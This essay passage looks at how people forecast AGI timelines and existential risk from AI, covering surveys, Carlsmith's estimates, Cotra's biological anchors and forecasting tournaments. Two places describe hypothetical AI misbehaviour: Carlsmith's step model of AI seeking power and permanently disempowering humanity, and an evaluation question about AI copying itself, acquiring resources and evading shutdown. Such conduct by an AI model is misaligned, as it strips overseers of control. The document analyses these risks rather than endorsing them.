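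There are several simpler explanations. The word "occupation" may bring to mind nurses, judges and priests, while "task" suggests something like an exam. The researchers who were asked about occupations had also just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, including one they expected to be among the last, and this could easily have made their final answer later. Some may have thought about when society would accept machines in every job, although the question was only about whether such machines could be built. Yudkowsky's own explanation is that people who can't estimate something say what seems respectable. That would also be a substitution, with "What would a sensible colleague answer?" as the substitute question.

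### Level and rate

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) of Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues shows how little one impression of an AI system reveals about how fast AI is improving. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Someone who watched it fail the rest could reasonably have called it clumsy, and might have concluded that AI would not do such work for decades.

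The observer was right that the agent was clumsy, but would have been wrong to infer from this how fast AI was improving, since an agent could score 2.5% whether progress was rapid or nonexistent. Impressions also depend on which model a person happens to use.

Knowing how fast scores are rising doesn't settle the date either. If the best score rose from 2.5% to 40% in a year, it gained about three percentage points a month, and at that rate it would reach 100% in about 19 more months. But it also doubled every three months, and if that continued, it would reach 100% in about four. The doubling has to stop because scores can't exceed 100%, but two measurements can't show when growth will slow. The last projects may also be much harder than the first. Even a perfect score wouldn't show when AI will be able to do work that freelancers don't do remotely, such as nursing. Someone who extrapolates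 the scores to a date for AGI has considered speed, but has still answered an easier question than when AGI will arrive.

### How much a new model should change an estimate

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern he had noticed in himself. When a new model comes out and people try it, many who weren't worried about existential risk from AI become much more worried. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But Carlsmith had expected rapid improvement, and he still felt a jolt when he used the models of early 2023. He suspects that his intuitions had ignored what he already believed until he could see it. If people can predict that a future model will alarm them, he argues, they should take account of that now.

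Probability theory puts a limit on how much more worried a coherent reasoner can expect to become. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, each weighted by how likely it is. Otherwise, they already have a reason to change it. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and let *q* be the chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%. In the cases where it does, it is at least 2% at that moment, and in the other cases it can't be below zero. So

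*q* × 2% ≤ 1%,

and *q* is at most 50%. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever reaching 10% is at most 10%. A person who says 1% but privately expects that the next few models will probably bring them to 10% should already be saying more than 1%. The same limit applies to timelines, for example to the probability that AGI will exist by 2035.

The limit doesn't forbid a person to predict the direction of the change. Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was then only a future possibility, will be "scary smart". This person would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so the estimate today should be

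0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Someone might think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart, and put the existential risk from AI at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is then 42%. When GPT-6 arrives, that estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero. Carlsmith has in mind a different error, in which someone says beforehand that even a scary smart GPT-6 would mean a risk of only 20%, which makes their overall estimate 18%. Then the model turns out to be as smart as they expected, and they jump to 50%.

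Carlsmith thinks he made this error himself. In a report, he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems were developed. But when he imagined standing in front of a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% worried. Soon after publishing the report, he more than doubled his estimate.

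Still, worry can sometimes rise predictably without error. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Grace, the passengers in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. When they pass that point and see no sign, their estimate should rise to 10%, and they should have expected that it probably would. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe should become slightly more worried as the years pass without a slowdown. But the passengers have no reason to raise their estimate to 50% just because the river looks the way they expected.

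A new model should change a timeline to the extent that it is more likely on a short timeline than on a long one. Suppose that in October 2025 someone gave AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. They also thought that a model had a 60% chance of scoring above 40% on the Remote Labor Index within a year if AGI was coming by 2035, but only a 10% chance if it wasn't. If a model then got such a score, their estimate should rise to 60%. If they had thought the score almost as likely without AGI by 2035, at 50%, their estimate should rise only to 23%. Trying the model themselves should change the estimate further only if it reveals something that the score didn't.

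The theory is hard to follow in practice because people rarely have a complete set of expectations about future models. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. If it was too low, it is better to say "oops" and correct it. He admits that close contact can mislead. A person with a phobia of flying will think a crash much more likely once on board, but has no reason to adopt that estimate in advance. He tends to trust his future reactions to AI more than his present ones, but calls this a judgement call.

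Published timelines have moved both earlier and later. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the researcher survey, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which respondents on average gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. This might be a sensible response to surprising progress or an overreaction to impressive chatbots, and the averages can't show which. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate later. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, he thought AGI was as likely as not by 2028, but by November his estimate was around 2030, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. He could compare events with his written forecast, so there is less reason to suspect that he was relying on an impression.

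### People who agree about current AI

If impressions of current AI determined people's timelines, those who agreed about the present should also agree about the future. The survey in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. In August 2026, 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions. In one set, they estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

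The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left these answers out. The staff did not have that option, though they could skip questions. Leaving out the "don't know" answers can't explain the gap. Even if 21% of the public had given that answer about the discovery and all of them were counted as expecting it, the public's share would rise only to about 52%.

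However, people can agree on a list of what AI can do and still have very different experiences of it. Among members of the public who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Perhaps the staff expect more because AI already does more for them, but that can't be the whole explanation either. Even if all the staff who didn't expect the discovery, 9% of the total, were among the 41% who reported smaller savings, 32 of those 41, or 78%, would still have expected it, twice the share among the public.

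The staff may know more about the rate of progress. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that the same employees produced more as they adopted new tools. People who have watched this happen have evidence about speed that occasional users lack, and some may have seen unreleased models. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to AI companies, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe in their company's future. The survey can't separate these explanations.

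The two groups seem to have similar theories about how AI will affect employment. On average, the staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed members of the public said 28%. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and about equally strongly so. Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different experiences of AI's capabilities.

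According to Park, the polling firm repeated the questions with 7,613 American adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. No other answer had changed as much. The typical person's answers implied that the American economy would grow 5.6% in 2030, barely up from 5.4%. The two polls used separate samples, so the change doesn't show that anyone tried a new model and then revised a forecast.

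An experiment could test for the substitution directly. Researchers would give all participants the same information about the best current systems and their rate of progress, then randomly assign half to use a strong model and half a weak one. If those who used the strong model gave earlier dates for AGI, the impression it made would have changed their answers, even though they knew nothing important that the others didn't.

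## How forecasters try to keep the answer tied to the question

The simplest safeguard against attribute substitution is for people to ask themselves which question they have really answered. Kaj Sotala, who writes about rationality and AI, recommends this, but psychologists have had poor results with similar warnings against other biases.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a real lawsuit about a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Participants had to decide whether the city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch the bridge. Their instructions defined negligence as ignoring a foreseeable flood risk of more than 10%. Among participants who knew only what the city had known, 24% found it negligent, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had followed. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable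 once it has happened. A third group knew about the flood and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% still found the city negligent.

Training helps more, but still leaves people overconfident. Yudkowsky also cites a study in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside their ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 34% of the time before training and 19% of the time afterwards.

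*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews more practical remedies. Individuals can list possibilities beyond the first that come to mind before evaluating any of them. Organisations can shuffle the options in a report for each reader, because people best remember the first and last items on a list. Experiments also suggest that people use base rates (how often something happens in general) better when they see them as graphs or draw samples from them. The paper proposes a tool that would let students sample possible futures for AI. But someone would have to decide how likely each future is, which people disagree about, and showing a bad estimate clearly would only make it more persuasive.

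### Questions that events can settle

A forecast that AGI is decades away can't be proved wrong for years. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky recalls a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. Their examples were a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs were then scoring 50% to 60%. Within months, scores on the schemas improved greatly but did not reach 80%.

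To answer Yudkowsky's question, the panellists had to think about particular tasks and what stood in the way of each, rather than rely on a general impression that AI is stupid. Because he asked for the least impressive feat, they also couldn't choose something safely remote, such as a cure for every disease. But a researcher could be right about dishwashers and still be wrong about AGI, or the reverse.

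A general problem with precise questions is that their answers can be hard to measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel that regularly answers questions about AI predicted when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. No simple measurement can establish all this, so the institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

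The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of such agreement and, assuming it comes, gave 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But an expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only

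0.8 × 50% = 40%.

The same expert gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065, again assuming that it comes at all. On a straight line between the two dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2058. This is still a forecast of a vote, which may come some time after the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this distinction itself. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving a question about how panellists would answer in the future.

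The panel also forecast a figure that is much easier to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Forecasters can learn from such a result within weeks, but it concerns software tasks, not every occupation.

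### Breaking the claim into steps

A forecaster can also split a hard question into smaller ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability of the whole path.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
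|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power than to build attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
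| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Critics can see from the table where they disagree with Carlsmith. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the third number and leave the rest alone. Six specific claims are also harder to dismiss for sounding like science fiction than a single scenario is.

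However, people can substitute an easier question at any of the steps. They may judge the first by how impressive current AI seems, the third by how polite their chatbot is, and the fifth by whether they can picture a takeover. If the same mood affects every answer, the errors multiply. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's numbers, with the last capped at 100%, raises the total to about 13%, about eight times the 1.6% that results from subtracting ten points from each.

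Seeing the probability of each part may also distort a judgment of the whole. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of each path to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Those experiments involved alternative paths, whose probabilities add up, while Carlsmith's steps must all happen. The experiments are therefore more relevant to forecasts that list many different ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

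Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In the note announcing the change, he gave the new total but didn't say which steps had changed. If he raised it because the old total didn't match his overall judgment, as his later essay suggests, that isn't necessarily a mistake. When the product of the steps' probabilities disagrees with an overall judgment, either could be wrong, and the forecaster can at least check the steps for errors.

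### Building a quantitative model

For timelines, the best-known attempt to replace impressions with calculation is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. Her starting points came from biology, so people call them biological anchors. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then over the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to reach the age of 30 it performs

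10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴

operations. This is the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems in the course of evolution. Cotra put several estimates based on artificial neural networks between the two. She then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and spending, worked out when each amount would be affordable, and weighted the results by how plausible she found each anchor. The median came out at around 2050.

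Yudkowsky criticized this approach in a December 2021 essay. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts. A machine that works differently from a brain may need a very different amount of computation, and how much it needs depends on what its designers know. On this view, the target question is when researchers will know how to build AGI with the hardware they have, and Cotra had instead answered the easier question of when they could afford an amount of computation derived from biology. Yudkowsky noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

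Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to set rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. If researchers could build transformative AI by some date using an expensive, unimaginative method, a cleverer method could only bring that date forward. The estimate would then be a reason to doubt very long timelines, even if it provided little evidence about how soon AI might come. This defence works only if the expensive method would succeed, which Yudkowsky was unwilling to assume.

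Cotra knew that she was using a stand-in and explained why, so her method isn't attribute substitution in the strict sense. Readers can reject her anchors, as Yudkowsky did, but they can't do the same with an unexplained feeling that AGI is decades away. Impressions can still affect how much weight each anchor gets, though. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the computation that developers can afford grew tenfold every three years, moving from one anchor to the other would shift the date by 51 years. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

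### Making forecasters argue

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants made private forecasts, then argued online in teams and revised their forecasts. They could win money for explanations their teammates found useful. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median final forecast for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

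These figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%, because they cover only extinction, while his estimate includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The experts were also volunteers, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions about 2024 or 2030, but not on questions about 2100. So they also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close. This deliberately substitutes one question for another, and some evidence suggests that it is useful. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a test of the method in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think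 about existential risks*). About 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for being right, and a third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. But the method works only if superforecasters are good at the questions being asked, and nobody has been able to check that for events in 2100.

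Months of argument between AI experts and superforecasters changed little. At the start, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Even that convergence is doubtful, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger watched some discussions stall over whose opinion counted. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion.

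Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. However, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

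By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

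That gives only limited reason to trust the experts on extinction as well, because they did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Both groups overestimated progress there. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, although taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

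Short-range questions would be more useful if their answers changed people's minds about the long-range one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions, and produced 75. Another of the institute's studies, in which 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, showed how hard it is to find questions that do this. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. The best short-range question they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap by 2030.

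One candidate was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without it, their estimate would fall only slightly, to about 0.09%.

The two groups disagreed far less when the institute changed the question. It asked for the chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would either cause human extinction or cause both a large fall in wellbeing and the loss of at least half the population. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be. Someone who hears the sceptics'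 estimate of "0.1% by 2100" and concludes that they think AI is safe is using a forecast for this century to answer whether AI is dangerous at all.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their answers raise doubts about all such estimates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

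The researchers then gave the same people ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier medians were 5% (1 in 20) and 2% (1 in 50), so the estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

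The researchers had added no argument about AI, so people's views of the danger can hardly have changed that much. Anchoring is an obvious possible explanation. People who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers, but the list gave them much smaller ones. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from a later version of the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. But unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, these examples were relevant, because they showed people what very small probabilities mean, which many may not have known.

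Karger thinks that people often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, because they have little experience with such rare events. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI while putting the chance at about 15%. Comparison with a known risk can correct this kind of error. Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. But she could reason from some knowledge of allergies, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

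Substitution could also explain the result. People may have asked themselves how real a prospect extinction felt, decided that it felt remote, and looked for a number to express this. The same feeling might have led them to answer 2% or 5% when asked for a percentage, and one in many millions when shown a list that included the chance of a newborn becoming president. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since people who don't understand small probabilities have more reason to rely on a feeling, and an example can determine which number they attach to it. But the researchers didn't measure the feeling, so their results can't show that it produced the answers.

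The results also don't show that the lower estimates are better. Someone who believes that extinction by 2100 has a 1-in-15-million chance should think it 50 times less likely than their own death by lightning, and many participants might have rejected that comparison if asked about it. The survey does rule out using either median as a precise measure of what the public believes, for example to calculate how much a government should spend on prevention.

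Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed, because they have thought about the risks before or are used to working with probabilities. Still, the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts' first median was 6%. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the list of examples on either group.

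Researchers would have to vary the answer scale and the examples independently to separate the explanations, since the survey changed both at once. They could also train some participants on small probabilities with known values and see whether the gap between the two scales shrank. To test for substitution, they would have to change how remote extinction feels without giving new evidence about its likelihood. By the time of the interview, the institute had begun a related experiment with risks whose true frequency is known. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold in a larger sample.
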